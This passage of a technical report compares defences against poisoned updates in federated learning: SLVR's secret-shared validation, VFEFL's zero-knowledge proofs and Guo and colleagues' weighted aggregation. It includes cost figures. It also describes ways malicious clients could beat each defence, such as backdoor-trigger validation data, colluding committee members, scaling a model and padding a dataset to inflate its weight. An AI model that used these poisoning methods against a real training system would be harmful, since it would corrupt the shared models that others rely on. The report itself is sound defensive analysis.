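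The method relies on secret sharing. To share the number 7 among three computers, a client could send them 20, −31 and 18, which add up to 7. No single share reveals anything about the number. The computers can add two hidden numbers by adding their shares, but to multiply them they must exchange messages, and a neural network performs a huge number of multiplications. The real scheme uses modular arithmetic and gives the computers overlapping shares, so two dishonest computers could combine theirs to recover the data. SLVR therefore assumes that fewer than half of the computers are dishonest, or at most one out of three.

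In each round, every client shares its update and some validation data. For each client, the computers randomly choose a committee of other clients' datasets on which to test its model. Client $i$'s score on client $j$'s data is

$$s_i^j = \text{Acc}(w_i, D_j) - \text{Acc}(w_{\text{previous}}, D_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the client's model, $w_{\text{previous}}$ is the last global model and $D_j$ is the validation data. If the accuracies are 82% and 80%, the score is 0.02. The computers combine the scores for each model, discard the models with the lowest results, and reject any update much larger than the median. They do all this on hidden values and reveal only the final combined update.

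A malicious client can still supply false validation data, such as images that contain the backdoor's trigger and are labelled with the attacker's chosen answer. An accomplice's poisoned model would get them all right and the previous global model would get them wrong, so the score would be close to 1, the maximum.

### How SLVR limits false data

With $m$ malicious clients, each committee has $2m+1$ members, so most members are always honest. The computers sort the scores, remove the highest $m/2$ and the lowest $m/2$, and average the rest. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, a committee has 21 members and the computers average the middle 11 scores.

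However, this rule needs slightly more than an honest majority. If six committee members are malicious and all give an accomplice a score of 1, the computers remove five of these scores and keep the sixth. That raises the average by up to about 0.09, which is probably more than the usual difference between honest models late in training.

This should be rare when 10% of clients are malicious. A random committee of 21 would have at least six malicious members about 0.5% of the time, so one of the ten malicious clients would benefit about once every 19 rounds. When 20% are malicious, the committee has 41 members and the computers remove the top ten scores. About 12% of committees would have more than ten malicious members, which would help two or three malicious clients each round and lower the scores of nearly ten honest ones. Using the median score would avoid this because most members of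 every committee are honest.

SLVR tested the effect of false validation data by giving the attacker more power than it would really have. Whenever the computers used a malicious client's data, the attacker could set the score to 1 for an accomplice and −1 for an honest client. SLVR proved that no other false scores would help the attacker more. A real attacker would find −1 very hard to achieve, because the previous model would have to get every example right and the honest client's new model every one wrong.

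The tests had 100 clients with non-IID data. The table shows accuracy under an attack adapted to each defence, after 500 rounds when 10% of clients were malicious and after 1,000 rounds when 20% were. The other defences were four checks on the size or direction of updates, chosen because they can work with secure aggregation. For each dataset, the table gives the best result among the four.

| Dataset | Best other defence, 10% malicious | SLVR, 10% malicious | SLVR, 20% malicious |
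|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 97.4% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8% | 83.0% | 87% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 43.1% | 83.6% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 72% |

On CIFAR-10, SLVR's accuracy was 77% to 78% under simpler attacks and only about four percentage points lower under the adapted attack. Its good results with 20% malicious clients suggest that the weakness in the scoring rule did little damage, perhaps because SLVR also limits the size of each update and averages up to 80 of them.

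The attacker could perhaps have done more harm, because it was more cautious than necessary. It sent a poisoned model only if the model's accuracy on the attacker's own data would have placed it in the top half of the honest models, but SLVR keeps the best 80% or 90%. The attacks were also all untargeted, so the tests do not show how well SLVR would stop a backdoor. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged could get a normal score on honest clients' data.

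### What secret sharing costs

The designers measured running time with only 10 and 20 clients, and two clients in the larger group were malicious. They ran all three computers on one laptop and simulated the network between them. The computers all followed the protocol, and protecting against one that cheated would increase the running time.

| Model and number of clients | Accuracy check, local network | Accuracy check, wide-area network | Data exchanged for the accuracy and size checks |
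|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (60,000 parameters), 20 clients | 20 seconds | 175 seconds | 0.15 GB |
| ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), 10 clients | 262 seconds | 35 minutes | 6.8 GB |
| ResNet-18, 20 clients | 429 seconds | 58 minutes | 11.7 GB |

At 58 minutes a round, 500 rounds would take about 20 days, not counting training. A version that measures how confident a model is in its answers, instead of how often it is right, takes about half as long and did equally well in the accuracy tests.

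These times also assume only ten validation examples per client, so one wrong answer changes the accuracy on a client's data by ten percentage points. Checking 100 clients would take more computation. With 20 clients and two attackers, the computers test 20 models on five datasets each, or 100 combinations. With 100 clients and ten attackers, they test 2,100. Much of this work could run in parallel on better equipment, but the SLVR paper acknowledges that larger systems remain computationally demanding.

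### Proofs attached to encrypted models

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove a statement about a secret number without revealing the number. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses such proofs to check a weight that each client calculates for its own encrypted model.

VFEFL needs only one server, which trains a baseline model on a small clean dataset and sends it to the clients. Each client trains its own model and calculates the weight

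$$y_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle W_i, W_0\rangle}{\langle W_i, W_i\rangle}\right)$$

where $W_i$ is the client's model and $W_0$ is the baseline, both treated as lists of numbers. To calculate $\langle W_i, W_0\rangle$, the client multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose the baseline is (1, 1) and the client's model is (2, 1). The weight is 3 / 5 = 0.6, so the client contributes 0.6 × (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6). If the client multiplies its model by ten, the weight falls to 0.06 and the contribution stays the same. A model of (−1, −1), which points the opposite way from the baseline, gets a weight of zero.

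But without a proof, the client could multiply its model by ten and claim a weight of 6. It would then contribute (120, 60), a hundred times what it should. The server later rescales the combined model to the baseline's length, but the false contribution could already dominate the combined model's direction.

To prevent this, the client proves that it used the formula to compute its weight from the model it encrypted. It also proves that it correctly produced its part of the decryption key. The clients' parts combine into a key that reveals only the weighted sum of their models, and a single faulty part could spoil the decryption. If a proof fails, the server can identify the client responsible and ask it to try again.

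For this report, proving correct computation is enough. The weight depends only on the encrypted model and the server's baseline, so the client cannot change it by choosing a misleading test dataset. Such a proof is not enough for votes, neuron rankings and losses, because they depend on private data.

The proof does not show how the client obtained its model. The statement it proves does not include the client's training data, so the client could train on mislabelled cars or invent the parameters. Cai and colleagues rely on the baseline to catch harmful models, so the server's data must resemble the clients', which is also a difficulty for FLTrust. A backdoored model that mostly agrees with the baseline would still get a positive weight.

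The amount of computation VFEFL needs depends heavily on the size of the model, because clients encrypt each parameter separately. To decrypt one parameter of the combined model, the server computes one pairing (an expensive operation on elliptic curves) for each client, plus two more. With 20 clients, a network the size of LeNet-5, which has about 60,000 parameters, would need about 1.3 million pairings per round, and ResNet-18 would need about 240 million. An implementation could combine many of these pairings, but the server must also solve a separate mathematical problem to recover each parameter. This is practical only if the hidden numbers are small, so clients would have to round their parameters.

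### A correct weight from false data

The difference between correct computation and genuine data is clearest when a client's private dataset determines its weight. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers organisations such as a bank whose data centres in different countries cannot share customer records. Staff label the data at each site, and a dishonest employee might falsify the site's weight to make the site's work look better.

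The weight rises with the number of examples and falls as either of two losses increases. One is the loss of the client's model on a small benchmark dataset held by the server, and the other is the loss of the global model on the client's data. The client and server calculate the weight using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Only the client can decrypt the result, so it could publish a different weight.

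A zero-knowledge proof can expose this lie. The server subtracts the published weight from the encrypted one, and the client proves that the difference is zero. According to the abstract, the scheme takes 1.2 times as long to run as existing approaches and requires 1.3 times as much communication.

But the weight is meaningful only if the client encrypts its real dataset. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 examples each and similar losses. One of them adds 8,000 copies of a photograph that the global model already classifies with near certainty. The copies add almost nothing to its loss but raise its count to 9,000, which gives it half the total weight. It could get the same weight by declaring a false sample count, but now it also has a valid proof.

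The benchmark provides some evidence about the client's data, because a client that trains on badly labelled examples will probably produce a model that scores poorly on the benchmark. However, this evidence comes from the server's own data, not from the proof.

### Can a server check that data are genuine?

Comparing a client's results with results on somebody else's data can expose false data but, as with FLTrust, can also penalise honest clients whose data are unusual. In a test by SLVR's designers, 100 clients started with MNIST's handwritten digits and then switched, 20 at a time, to photographs of house numbers. Two of the defences that relied on a fixed set of MNIST images rejected every update from the switched clients. SLVR adapted because its validation data changed too, but the designers had turned off its limit on the size of updates for this test.

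SLVR would help a single unusual hospital less, because most committees would test that hospital's model on other hospitals' data. The model could easily score in the lowest 10%, which SLVR always discards.

Signatures from the equipment that records the data could help. If a hospital scanner signed and numbered every image, the server could check where the images came from and notice gaps in the sequence. The server could then choose test images at random, so the hospital could not select them. But the signatures would not verify the labels that doctors add later, and a malicious hospital could still tamper with the scanner or scan misleading material.

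The table compares the four methods. The figures come from different models and computers, so they are not a ranking by speed.

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware (Rieger and colleagues) | The approved program tested the models | The hardware is sound, and most voters supply honest data | 29.5 seconds for 20 models, compared with 18.1 without protection |
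| Secret-shared validation data (*SLVR*) | The computers ran the test on the data that clients supplied | Most of the computers are honest, and malicious clients are a small minority | 58 minutes per round for the accuracy check with ResNet-18 and 20 clients on a wide-area network |
| Proofs on encrypted models (Cai and colleagues) | The weight matches the encrypted model and the server's baseline | The server's clean data resemble the clients' data | About 1.3 million pairings per round for 20 clients and 60,000 parameters, calculated from the formula |
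| Proofs on encrypted weights (Guo and colleagues) | The published weight matches the encrypted result | Clients encrypt their real datasets | 1.2 times the running time and 1.3 times the communication of existing approaches |
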